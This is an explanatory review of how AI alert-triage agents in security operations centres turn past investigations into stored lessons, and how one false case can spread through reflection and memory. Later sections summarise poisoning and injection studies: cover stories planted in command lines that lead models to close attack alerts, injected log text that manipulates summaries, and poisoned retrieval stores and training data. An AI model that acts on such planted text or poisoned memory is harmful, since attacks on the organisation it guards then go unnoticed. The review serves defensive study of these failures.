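# How security agents turn past cases into general triage rules, and how one false case can spread

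## How closed cases become triage rules

Intrusion detection software raises far more alerts than people can study in depth. Alert triage means deciding whether to close each alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Teams in security operations centres (SOCs) make these decisions, and AI agents can now do part of the job. These agents are language models with tools that let them search logs for evidence before deciding. Some also review their closed investigations, write general rules based on them, and apply those rules to new alerts.

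With a good triage rule, nobody has to repeat the same investigation hundreds of times. But a rule based on one mistaken investigation can cause the same mistake just as often, including on alerts that have little to do with the original. Researchers have studied this mostly in agents that do chores in simulated households, solve puzzles or answer questions about medical records, so claims about alert triage are often inferences from other kinds of work.

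### What a verdict records

Tier 1 is the first round of alert triage in a SOC. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. An analyst who receives an unnecessary escalation loses some time but discovers the error, whereas an alert that the agent closes by mistake may get no further review, so the attack can continue unnoticed.

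When an investigation ends, the analyst or the agent records a verdict. Sentinel, Microsoft's product for collecting security logs and managing incidents, requires one before an incident can be closed. The five options are true positive, benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), two kinds of false positive (faulty alert logic and faulty data), and undetermined. The analyst can then add a comment for anyone who refers back to the incident.

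A false positive is an alert in which the detector was wrong, while a benign positive is one in which it correctly identified an event that was harmless in the circumstances. Expel, a company that monitors other firms' networks, gives the example of psexec, a tool for running commands on remote machines. The signature fires on the activity it was written to detect, but in context that activity is no threat. Most of Expel's behavioural signatures end up in this category. Benign positives are also common among Microsoft's customers. Of the incidents that their analysts had graded, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) counted 46% as benign positives, 35% as false positives and 19% as true positives.

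So the most common verdict in that data holds for a particular script, account or machine. A rule that keeps the verdict but drops those details leaves out what made the verdict correct.

Analysts were turning single cases into rules before language models did. In Sentinel, an analyst can create an automation rule from a false-positive incident to close later incidents of the same kind. According to Microsoft, the software fills in conditions from the incident, such as its IP address, and the analyst can keep them or widen them, for instance from one address to a subnet. The rule expires after 24 hours unless the analyst sets a later time. This expiry lowers the chance that the rule will close a real attack. Engineers who edit the detection query can narrow an exception further by combining conditions, so that it applies only to one user at one address. By contrast, a plain-English rule in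 an agent's memory has conditions only if the model wrote them, and an expiry date only if the agent's designer provided for one.

### From closed case to stored lesson

An agent's case memory, which researchers also call episodic memory, holds records of single past investigations, each with its evidence and verdict. A lesson is a reusable rule, summary, heuristic or skill that the agent writes from one or more past cases. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. These three episodes may become a single record that the user prefers day before month. Reflection is the step in which the model reads past cases and writes lessons. Consolidation is the whole process, from selecting the cases to storing the lessons. These terms come from research on human memory, and *Learning to Remember*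 (2026) warns against taking them as evidence that the software remembers as people do.

Agents that write lessons for themselves became prominent in 2023. *Generative Agents* (2023) described 25 characters in a simulated town, each with a running record of its observations. Two or three times a simulated day, when the importance scores of recent events added up to a high enough total, the language model read the latest 100 records, posed questions about them and wrote down conclusions, such as that one character was dedicated to his research. The system stored each conclusion with the observations, along with pointers to the records the model had cited, and later conclusions could build on earlier ones. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) used lessons only to retry the same task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and the agent kept usually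 one to three of these notes for its next try. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) carried lessons across tasks. Their agent stored its past attempts and, separately, a list of insights that the model voted on. Each new insight started with a count of 2, gained a point for every upvote or edit, lost one for every downvote, and was removed at zero.

In a triage agent of this kind, consolidation starts when an investigation closes, and some verdicts will be wrong. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, and gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Empty search results were a frequent cause. When the agent's queries for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if a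 lack of records meant there was no attack. The researchers' own design, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict, missed 7 of the 225, or 3.1%. Nearly all of these attack alerts came from scans of web servers, so the rates may not apply to other attacks. The benchmark also scored each alert separately and did not test what happens after an agent stores a wrong verdict and learns from it. An attacker could also deliberately cause a wrong verdict by staging activity that looks like routine administration.

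Next, the agent records the case. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual record as a pair made up of the task and what the agent did about it. For triage, that would be the alert, the searches, the evidence and the verdict. At this stage, a false case still concerns only one script on one machine, and anyone who reopens it can see what the agent looked at.

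The model then reflects on a batch of records, and its instructions matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues asked for rules that are "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" and told the model not to mention the individual trials. The model could also edit any existing rule that was "not general enough". These instructions were reasonable for the tasks they had in mind. In a typical case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails three times at a programming problem because it forgot that the input list might be empty, and concludes that it should always check for empty inputs. Applied too widely, that lesson adds an unnecessary line of code, but a triage lesson that tells the agent to stop looking can do more harm.

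A lesson's scope conditions are the details that limit where it applies, such as a host, a script, an account or a parent process (the program that started the suspicious one). Over-generalisation means writing a lesson with fewer scope conditions than its source cases support. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. As the model rewrote lessons about picking an object up and putting it somewhere, the lessons lost their conditions and then misled the agent on tasks where it also had to clean the object on the way. The agents had learned from useful examples, so bad input could not explain the failure. The experiment did not involve alert triage, but the difference between those tasks is a reasonable analogue for two PowerShell launches that differ in one argument.

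The agent now stores the lesson, perhaps after a write gate (a check that a proposed lesson must pass), and may merge it with older ones. Some designs protect lessons more than cases at this stage. The consolidation prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) has the model retell old events in less and less detail but keep the knowledge it has already extracted intact. That knowledge "is not judged again", though a later statement may revise it. This rule is meant to prevent the gradual loss of useful facts, but it also keeps a false fact in place after the details that could have exposed it are gone.

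Finally, when a new alert arrives, the agent consults its memory, and designs differ in what they retrieve. Agents that keep cases usually look for the few most similar ones; an intrusion-detection agent in the study by Xiong and colleagues retrieved three for each query. ExpeL also retrieved similar past attempts, but it put its full list of insights into the instructions for every task. A false case retrieved by similarity has to resemble the new alert to affect the agent's decision, whereas a false lesson in a list like ExpeL's is always present, and its wording alone determines which alerts it seems to cover. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because it scores higher in retrieval. Their survey doesn't measure this effect, but the concern is relevant to triage, where the purpose of an investigation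 is to examine fresh evidence.

### Reach and harm

In this invented example, a company manages its machines with an administration tool that launches PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Attackers also use PowerShell, so the detector raises an alert for each launch. It raises 600 alerts a month, 3 of them for malicious launches. The triage agent wrongly closes an alert for a malicious script as benign.

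Suppose the agent stores this as a case that includes the script's details. The case matches 2 alerts a month, both repeats of the same malicious script. If reflection then turns the case into the lesson "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign", the lesson matches all 600 monthly alerts. Reach, the number of later alerts to which a stored case or lesson applies, has grown 300-fold.

The lesson reaches 300 times as many alerts as the case, but the harm grows far less. The other 597 alerts are harmless, and the lesson is meant to close them. Harm comes only from the malicious alerts within reach, multiplied by how often the agent follows its memory. If the agent follows its memory 80% of the time and catches every attack when it does not, the case leads to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 missed attacks a month. The lesson leads to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is 50% more.

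Suppose attackers discover that launches from the admin tool go unexamined and start working through it, so that 20 of the monthly alerts are now malicious. The old case still matches only 2 of them, so its harm stays at 1.6, but the lesson matches all 20, and its harm rises to 16. The agent's memory is the same in both scenarios. The lesson does more harm because attackers now exploit its wide reach. An estimate of harm based on last month's alerts is therefore a poor guide to the harm an over-general lesson will do against attackers who adapt.

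Two of the assumptions overstate the agent's ability or simplify its behaviour. The first is that it catches every attack on which it does not follow memory. Suppose instead that it misses 40% of those, which is about the lowest miss rate among the five designs in the study by Tsegai and colleagues. Monthly misses in the quiet scenario are then about 2.2 with the case and 2.6 with the lesson. After the attackers move, they are about 9 and 17.6, so the gap is about twofold instead of tenfold. It shrinks because a weak agent misses many attacks even when it does not follow memory. A false lesson therefore does the most damage to an agent that would otherwise triage well.

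The other assumption is that the agent follows a case and a lesson equally often. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to reproduce a stored result when the new task closely resembles the old one, which they call experience-following. This suggests that an agent would follow a near-identical case more often than a general lesson. But a general lesson can read like an instruction, which could make the agent follow it more often. Either difference would change the figures, and the 80% is a placeholder until somebody measures both rates in a triage agent.

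### How a lesson gathers support, or loses it

In the quiet month, when 3 of the 600 alerts are malicious, the agent follows its lesson on 80% of the alerts and closes those 480 as benign. The closures go into case memory like any others. At the next reflection, the model finds 480 investigations of PowerShell from the admin tool, all closed as benign, so the lesson looks like one of the best-supported rules in the store. But the agent closed those alerts because of the lesson, so the only independent evidence for it is still one case, which was wrong.

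An ExpeL-style vote count would show this feedback loop. The published version of ExpeL doesn't have the loop, because it gathered its experience in a training stage and applied the insights afterwards, but a triage agent that kept learning from its own closures could. If the agent reflected on the 480 closures in batches of 20 and upvoted the lesson each time, 24 upvotes would raise the count from 2 to 26, and removing the lesson would then take 26 downvotes.

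The circle is hard to notice because the lesson is nearly always right. On average, about 478 of the 480 closures are correct, because attacks are rare and not because of anything the agent established. An auditor who rechecked 50 closures at random would find a missed attack only about one time in five. After the attackers have moved in, the same audit would find one about four times in five, but by then the company is missing 16 attacks a month. Deleting the lesson may not fix the problem, since the closures it produced remain in case memory and the agent could write the lesson again from them the next time it reflects.

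Experiments support part of this account. Xiong and colleagues gave each of three agents a starting memory and compared two policies: storing every finished task, or storing only those whose output matched the known correct answer. The agent that queried medical records reached 13.0% accuracy when it stored everything, 38.9% when it stored only correct results, and 16.9% when its starting memory was left unchanged. When it stored everything, it used wrong records as examples for new tasks, then stored the results as further examples. The intrusion-detection agent, the closest of the three to security work, lost far less accuracy. It scored 60.0% when it stored everything, 63.3% when it stored only correct results, and 60.3% with its memory unchanged. Self-confirmation among stored cases therefore occurs, but its effect can be slight, and this experiment did not test written lessons. The stricter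 policy also relied on knowing the right answers, which a SOC does not have for alerts it closed and never reviewed.

Dilution can limit the spread of a false case. When a model reflects on several records together, the correct ones may weaken the false one's influence. For example, a batch might contain the false case and 19 genuine maintenance jobs, each with a signed script and an approved change request, while the malicious script in the false case has neither. A model that notices this difference could write that signed scripts with an approved request are benign, and the false case would not affect the lesson.

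The same batch could have the opposite effect. All 20 records come from the same tool and carry the verdict "benign", so a model that summarises only the verdicts would arrive at the broad lesson, with more apparent support than the false case alone could have given it. Correct cases weaken the influence of a false one only if the summary preserves a difference between them. An attack that the agent had caught and escalated would provide the clearest contrast, but few batches would include one in a queue where 597 of 600 alerts are harmless.

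Whether consolidation amplifies a false case therefore has to be tested, and can't be inferred from batch size alone. Researchers can plant one misleading case among varying numbers of correct ones and measure how much of its influence survives. For triage, the most informative test would compare how many later attacks the agent misses when the same planted case is stored unchanged and when it is stored after reflection.

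## Triage agents that learn from past investigations

Three triage agents with published designs store different things. Vinay Vobbili's agent stores whole cases, and Stellar Cyber's stores the reasons analysts give when they correct it. REFINE, from Baidu and East China Normal University, stores a written triage procedure and revises it against past verdicts. The designs also differ in how strongly the stored item constrains the next verdict, which affects the damage from a false case as much as what the agent stores does.

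### Precedents and corrections

Vobbili's blog post *Giving an AI SOC a Memory* describes his system, in which one language model plays eight SOC roles. The software logs each role's verdict, confidence, evidence and reason. Before deciding on a new alert, an agent looks up earlier cases that share a hard indicator with it, such as a file hash, a domain, an IP address or a named attacker. The software adds the old verdict and its reasoning to the prompt as precedent, and the model judges whether the resemblance is meaningful.

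This design has no reflection step, so a false case doesn't become a general rule, but it does resurface whenever its indicator appears again. If the agent wrongly closes an alert about a malicious domain, the next alert for that domain will come with a benign precedent, even though it may well be part of the same attack. A false case also affects more alerts when its indicator is a common one. The address of a company's web proxy could appear in thousands of unrelated alerts, whereas a hash matches one file.

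Vobbili leaves open whether precedent helps. He warns that it could anchor an agent on an outdated verdict, or teach the agent to over-escalate because it escalated a similar case last week. He therefore made precedent something he can turn off, so that he can compare the agent's accuracy with and without it on more than 32,000 historical tickets, each marked by whether a person escalated it. He doesn't report the result.

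Stellar Cyber sells a triage platform that stores something shorter, the reason an analyst gives for overriding a verdict. For example, an analyst might explain that PowerShell activity on a certain host is patch automation. The platform applies that reason to the next matching alert, but the company describes this as influence and not a hard rule, so the model can still decide otherwise. Because a person supplies the reason, the model has less room to over-generalise. But if an attacker fools the analyst, the platform stores a false lesson with a human's authority behind it.

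The company has published one test of the feature. It had several AI reviewers blindly judge each of 150 alerts from a production environment, using a human expert's labels to anchor their judgments. It then stored a correction for each alert whose original verdict was wrong and ran triage on those alerts again. In the rerun, about 13% of verdicts were right without memory and about 52% with it.

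These are a vendor's own figures, and Stellar Cyber cautions that they come from internal tests on a controlled set. It doesn't state how many of the 150 alerts needed correcting. It also reran the same alerts that the corrections came from, so the test can show that the agent uses a correction, but not how the correction affects similar alerts, where an over-general lesson would cause damage. Even with the right answer in memory, the agent got about 48% of these alerts wrong. A false correction might also fail to change many verdicts, if it influences the agent no more than a true one does.

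### How REFINE evolves a skill

Chen, Long and Wang (2026) note in *REFINE* that good triage depends on local knowledge, and that a fixed prompt goes out of date as an organisation's important machines, business context and tolerance for risk change. Their agent follows a skill, a structured document of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) that contains core principles, a triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The skill sets out the whole decision procedure for a type of alert, so it constrains later verdicts much more than a precedent does.

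The system learns from an evolution set of 100 past alerts, each with a recorded verdict of "dismiss" or "escalate". Accuracy is the share of all alerts on which the agent's verdict matches the recorded one. Recall is the share of "escalate" alerts that the agent also escalates. The goal is to maximise accuracy while keeping recall at exactly 1.0, because a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation.

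First, a model reads the entire evolution set and writes an initial skill. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent skill from a pool of good candidates, favouring those with high scores.
2. It draws a batch of five alerts, looking for the parent's blind spots. Missed threats come first, then needless escalations, then alerts that the parent got right.
3. The agent triages the batch, and a model reads its reasoning, with feedback on what went wrong, and revises the skill. This can happen up to three times. A revision survives only if recall on the batch doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
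4. If a revised skill reaches recall 1.0 on the batch, the system tests the most accurate such skill on all 100 alerts and considers it for the pool.

After 1,000 single-alert trials, the system releases the most accurate of the skills in the pool that have recall 1.0 on the full evolution set. If no skill qualifies, it releases none and people triage the alerts.

That last check, the recall gate, provides most of the protection against missed threats. The score used to pick parents gives 3 points for a correct dismissal, 1 for a correct escalation, 0 for a needless escalation and −1 for a missed threat. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, dismissing it scores 3(1 − *p*) − *p* on average, and escalating it scores *p*. Dismissal therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.6, so selecting on score alone would favour a skill that closes alerts with a 50% chance of being attacks.

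Chen and colleagues tested the design on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. Phishing alerts involved suspicious emails, and host-process alerts involved command lines and which program had started which. NTLM-Hash alerts involved access to LSASS, the Windows process that handles login credentials. PROC2_HEYE alerts involved command and control, meaning contact between an infected machine and its attacker. For each kind, the test set contained 150 alerts from a later period than the evolution set.

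The comparison included the same model without a skill and two general methods that use reflection to improve an agent's instructions. GEPA searches among competing prompts, while ACE keeps adding rules to a playbook. Both used the same model, alerts and budget as REFINE, but neither had a recall requirement. Each cell in the table below gives recall and then accuracy on the later alerts, averaged over three runs.

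| Alert type | "Escalate" alerts in test set | No skill | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 of 150 | 0.98 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.63 |
| Host process | 60 of 150 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| NTLM-Hash | 19 of 150 | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.54 |
| PROC2_HEYE | 5 of 150 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.98 |

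REFINE reached recall 1.0 on all four evolution sets and kept it on three of the four later sets. On host processes it missed about 12 of 60 threats, fewer than any other method. Its perfect recall on PROC2_HEYE is weak evidence because the set has only five attacks, and a skill that misses 45% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

REFINE's safety also meant that it left many benign alerts open. On the later phishing alerts, it closed only about a third of those that analysts had dismissed. On NTLM-Hash, its accuracy fell from 0.91 on the evolution set to 0.54 on the test set. Chen and colleagues traced this drop to new software at the company, as 87.7% of the later benign alerts came from processes absent from the evolution set. The skill correctly dismissed 87.5% of benign alerts from familiar processes but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. The skill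 was too narrow, which wasted analysts' time but didn't hide attacks. So reflecting on past cases doesn't always produce rules that are too general, at least when the system rejects any skill that misses a known threat.

GEPA and ACE don't have that requirement, and ACE escalated 99% of the host-process threats in its evolution set but only 58% of those in the later set. The recall gate alone doesn't explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues afterwards applied the gate to all of ACE's playbooks, no phishing playbook passed, and the host-process playbooks that passed still caught only 57.5% of the later threats.

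Removing either the system's initial skill or its search for blind spots had a similar effect. In three runs without one and three without the other, the system never reached a recall of 1.0 on the host-process evolution set.

### Attacks labelled as benign

The labels in both the evolution and test sets are the verdicts that the company's analysts recorded in their daily work, so a recall of 1.0 means that the agent escalated every alert the analysts escalated. Chen and colleagues say these verdicts reflect the company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not a universal ground truth. When analysts disagree about similar alerts, the researchers attribute this to different standards rather than labelling errors. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the alerts or labels.

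The recall constraint seems unable to count an attack that an analyst dismissed. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues didn't test wrong labels, but the published details allow a fairly close check. Analysts escalated 8 of the 100 NTLM-Hash alerts in the evolution set. If one of the other 92 was also an attack, a skill that escalates the 8 and dismisses the ninth would pass the gate with a recorded recall of 8/8, although its true recall would be 8/9, or 0.89.

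The rest of the loop would push the skill towards the mistake. If the skill escalated the ninth attack, the label would make that escalation count as needless. The search for blind spots would select the alert for correction, and the feedback to the model would mark its verdict as wrong. Dismissing the attack would raise the parent score by 3 points and accuracy by one percentage point.

In an NTLM-Hash run that Chen and colleagues published in detail, one wrongly dismissed alert could have changed which skill was released. Late in the run, one candidate skill reached accuracy 0.94 but missed one of the eight threats, an alert about obscure software with a valid signature and no identifying information. The gate rejected that skill in favour of one with accuracy 0.91 that caught all eight. If an analyst had dismissed the missed alert, both skills would have had recall 7/7, with accuracy 0.95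 for the rejected skill and 0.90 for the chosen one. The gate would then have released the skill that misses the attack.

This calculation assumes that the search would have produced the same candidates with a different label, but it might not have. It also doesn't measure how many later attacks the released skill would miss. But the fault was in how the skill judged trusted identity, so it could affect other signed programs as well as the one in the false case.

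The correctly labelled attacks offer some protection against a wrong label, because an over-general benign rule fails the gate if it also covers an attack that an analyst recognised. Earlier in the same run, the model wrote a rule for excluding trusted local software. The rule required four conditions but still dismissed two of the eight known threats, so the gate would have kept that skill out of use. The host-process evolution set had 40 recognised threats to test against, but NTLM-Hash had only 8 and PROC2_HEYE had 9, so a bad rule could pass much more easily on those two sets.

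The instructions to the model also help. The model must state where each benign exception applies and where it doesn't, and look for what really distinguishes similar alerts with different verdicts. But if one of those verdicts is wrong, the distinguishing detail may be an accident. The model could learn that a missing company name makes a program safe, only because the one wrongly dismissed attack lacked it.

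After deployment, the design calls for people to check a sample of the alerts the agent closed, and one missed threat triggers a new round of evolution. The system then builds a new evolution set from recent verdicts only, so a false case can drop out as it ages. This works less well if the recent verdicts include alerts the agent closed while using the faulty skill.

Even a sensible decision to dismiss an alert can mislead an agent that learns from it, because dismissed alerts aren't always harmless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a threat indicator that analysts used to escalate and now dismiss because the company blocks it at the network's edge. A lesson drawn from those dismissals holds only while the block stays in place.

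### Wrong verdicts without an attacker

False cases can enter memory without anyone planting them. On ALERT-BENCH, the replay benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues described earlier, the worst of the five common agent designs missed 70.2% of attack alerts. The share of closed alerts that were really attacks is more useful for judging case memory. Based on their counts, that share was about 8% for the best design and 14% for the worst.

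About 18% of the benchmark's alerts were attacks, far more than in a real queue. If 1 alert in 200 were an attack and the agent missed 40% of them, about 1 in 500 of the cases it closed would be a missed attack. A store of 10,000 closed cases would hold about 20 of these false cases. Most might never influence a lesson, but the verdicts alone wouldn't show which cases were false.

Whether an investigation found any records gives some indication of whether its closure was correct. Across the five designs, 1,148 closures followed investigations in which no search returned any records, and 211 of those closures (18%) dismissed an attack. An agent could exclude such cases from reflection, or at least mark them as unsupported.

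Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate on this benchmark. One design that reviewed its verdicts before finishing corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues did better with their own design, in which a separate judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them wrong. But all 31 were needless escalations, so this result doesn't show that the judge can catch a false dismissal before it reaches memory.

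The five designs all ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models have done much better on some tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97.1% of 35 alerts correctly, although it missed one of the five real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly in another set and missed no real attacks. But as Tsegai and colleagues point out, the agent in that benchmark gets a relevant recording of network traffic. On ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to work out what to search for.

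In a simulation from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a better model didn't remove the problem either. Canale modelled a large company's systems on Google's published infrastructure and had language models triage his detectors' alerts. The detectors found 39 attacks. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them, and the stronger Gemini 4 did so for 12.

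His recommended pipeline was much safer. It sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close the others only when its reported confidence is high. Over three simulated runs, Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its verdict, though it hid four in three further runs. But in the first three runs, the model closed 109 alerts that contained attack events. Analysts could still find those attacks because each had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. Canale's agent has no case memory. If it had one, it would wrongly store those 109 alerts as benign unless someone linked them to the attacks found through the other alerts.

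Attackers can also add false cases deliberately. Canale let an automated attacker write into fields that a real attacker would control, such as a command line or a written justification, and try again after each failure. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, but cover stories often did, such as a claim that a debugger was authorised for an urgent fix. The flash-lite model closed 22% of the attack alerts on the first attempt and 56% within eight, excluding those it had already closed without the attacker's text. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt and no more within four. An agent that saved its reason for closing such an alert would also save the cover story, which already reads like a lesson about authorised maintenance.

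Summaries may be easier to manipulate than verdicts. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in logs that GPT-4o-mini read while acting as an analyst's assistant. Their most effective attack on summaries succeeded 96% of the time without defences and 38% of the time when they constrained the model's output. Reflection is also a form of summarising, so planted text might end up in a lesson, although they didn't test stored memory.

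### Direct evidence from security operations

Most triage agents in the research literature don't yet learn this way. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work as relying on static policies, including *CORTEX* (2025), a system that divides triage among several cooperating agents. An agent that starts every alert afresh can repeat a mistake, but it can't turn the mistake into a rule for later cases, which limits the current risk of a false lesson spreading. The research doesn't show how many commercial products keep a memory, though Stellar Cyber already sells one that does. Systems also learned from past verdicts before agents began writing lessons. *CORTEX* mentions AACT, an earlier system that learned to close benign alerts by imitating analysts' past actions.

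No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons the lessons a security operations agent draws from past cases. Searches of research preprints found none, though vendors may have tested this privately. The closest experiments each leave out some part of the problem.

In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) attacked a store of raw records. Their detector classified network traffic by looking up the five most similar records among 2,000 labelled examples. The researchers planted copies of attack records relabelled "benign" and measured macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives every type of traffic equal weight. With 30% poisoning, the score fell from 0.270 to 0.167. It barely changed with 1% poisoning, and didn't change with one or two planted records.

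Apurba and colleagues attribute the flat result to dilution, because the model reads a false record alongside four correct ones. A simpler possibility is that the false records came up too rarely to matter. They ran 499 test queries with five lookups each, or about 2,500 lookups over 2,000 records, so the average record came up only once or twice. One or two false records could hardly have moved the overall score even if they had changed the verdict each time. The detector was also weak; XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.678 on the same traffic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how one false case affects the alerts that most resemble it, and none about lessons.

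*Membrane* (2026) comes closer to learned lessons, but its memory helps a guard decide which user requests an AI agent should refuse. In one test, an attacker supplied false feedback, which the guard's learning process turned into stored entries. With 20% poisoning, harmful requests got through 2.5% of the time, up from 2.1%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The guard seldom retrieved the false entries, and a checking step discarded over a third of those it did retrieve. In a harsher test, the attacker wrote entries directly into the store, and harmful requests still got through no more than 2.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the guard treating entries as non-binding context. This lends some support to the looser designs of Vobbili and Stellar Cyber, where the model can overrule its memory. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026)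 also attacks a defence through its normal learning process, but that defence doesn't triage alerts either.

Two other experiments involved alert triage, but the models learned through training, not from written memory. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained two small models on poisoned data until they consistently dismissed real alerts about one chosen user. Canale found that a model could learn to close too many alerts even when the labels were correct. After ordinary training on labelled alerts, his small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types it hadn't seen before. After further training that rewarded good verdicts, it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run. He suspects the cause was the reward, which favored closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%.

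## Keeping cases compared with keeping lessons

An agent can use past investigations without storing any lessons, as Vobbili's does. It can read retrieved cases directly or write temporary advice from them. Whether it should also keep that advice depends partly on how far a mistake spreads through saved lessons compared with saved cases. The relevant experiments involve ordinary errors with no attacker, and nearly all come from outside security.

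### How stored cases spread errors

The storage comparison by Xiong and colleagues showed that raw cases can spread errors even when an agent keeps no lessons. They also measured how closely each agent followed the cases it retrieved. For every new task, they scored how similar the task was to the retrieved one and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. The two scores rose together in all three agents, which is their evidence for experience-following.

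That correlation doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues ran a better test on an agent that plans a car's path over the next few seconds. For each storage policy, they compared the normal agent with a version that retrieved the same past situations, but with the correct path for each one instead of the agent's own stored plan. The gap between the two measures how much the errors in memory reduce performance.

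Over the run of 2,000 tasks, the agent fell further behind the version with an error-free memory when it stored every plan, and also when a language model judged which plans to store. When it stored only plans close to the correct path, it caught up and eventually did better than that version. Overall success was 32.5% when it stored everything, 37.0% with the language model as judge and 50.9% with the strict filter. An agent whose memory never grew reached 40.5%, so it did better than the one that relied on the language model's judgment.

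The driving agent retrieves one past case per task, so if that case is false, no correct case can offset it. The intrusion-detection agent retrieves three, and its performance barely dropped when it stored every case. The offsetting effect of correct cases might explain part of that, but the agents differ in too many other ways to tell.

Whether deleting bad cases helped also depended on the judge. Xiong and colleagues had the agents drop any case that had repeatedly led to poor results. The intrusion-detection agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. A triage agent would usually have only a language model's judgment.

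### Four memory designs

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared stored cases directly with stored lessons. They gave the same agent four kinds of memory:

- Cases only. The agent retrieves up to five similar past attempts, with their outcomes.
- Lessons only. It retrieves rules, summaries and skills that it wrote earlier.
- Both.
- Cases with temporary lessons. The agent stores only cases, writes advice for the task at hand, and discards the advice afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this anti-persistence.

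With temporary lessons, the agent can use its retrieved cases in four ways. It can read them unaltered, extract patterns of action from successful attempts, write a broader strategy from successful attempts, or write warnings from failed ones. It favours the approach that has worked best on similar tasks, but adds a bonus for approaches it has seldom tried and subtracts a small penalty for the extra call to the model.

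The researchers tested the agents in ALFWorld (the household simulation), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary science experiments). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and then the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They repeated everything three times with each of three models. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over the three environments.

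| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Cases only | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Cases with temporary lessons | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

An agent with only stored lessons beat an agent with no memory in all nine combinations of model and environment. But cases alone did better than lessons alone in seven of the nine. In the other two, both on household tasks, lessons alone led by about a point or less.

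Adding lessons to a store of cases also lowered success in seven combinations, and both exceptions used Gemma, the model that did best without memory. Llama, the weakest model, lost nearly all the benefit of its cases once it also had lessons. A more capable model may be better at ignoring a lesson that doesn't fit, but three models are too few to establish that.

Temporary lessons outperformed these designs and four other agents in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both with Gemma, keeping both cases and lessons did better on science tasks (56.3% against 54.1%), and Reflexion did better on household tasks (98.0% against 97.3%). Although the temporary-lesson design can write new advice for each task, it averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for cases alone and 10.2 for lessons alone. The agent sometimes skipped the writing step, and in some environments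 it finished its tasks in fewer steps.

None of these figures measures how far an error spreads. A stored lesson could do worse than a case because it leaves out useful detail, and advice written for the current task has the advantage of being about that task. A narrower comparison removes some of this uncertainty. Two versions of the agent wrote advice for the current task, but one stored it for later tasks and the other discarded it. With Llama, success was 26.7% with storage and 54.7% without it on household tasks, and 34.0% and 46.3% on shopping. The differences were smaller with Qwen, at 92.7% and 96.0% on household tasks and 47.3% and 54.0% on shopping. Storing the advice lowered success in all four tests, but this could be because old advice took up room in the instructions rather than because it was wrong.

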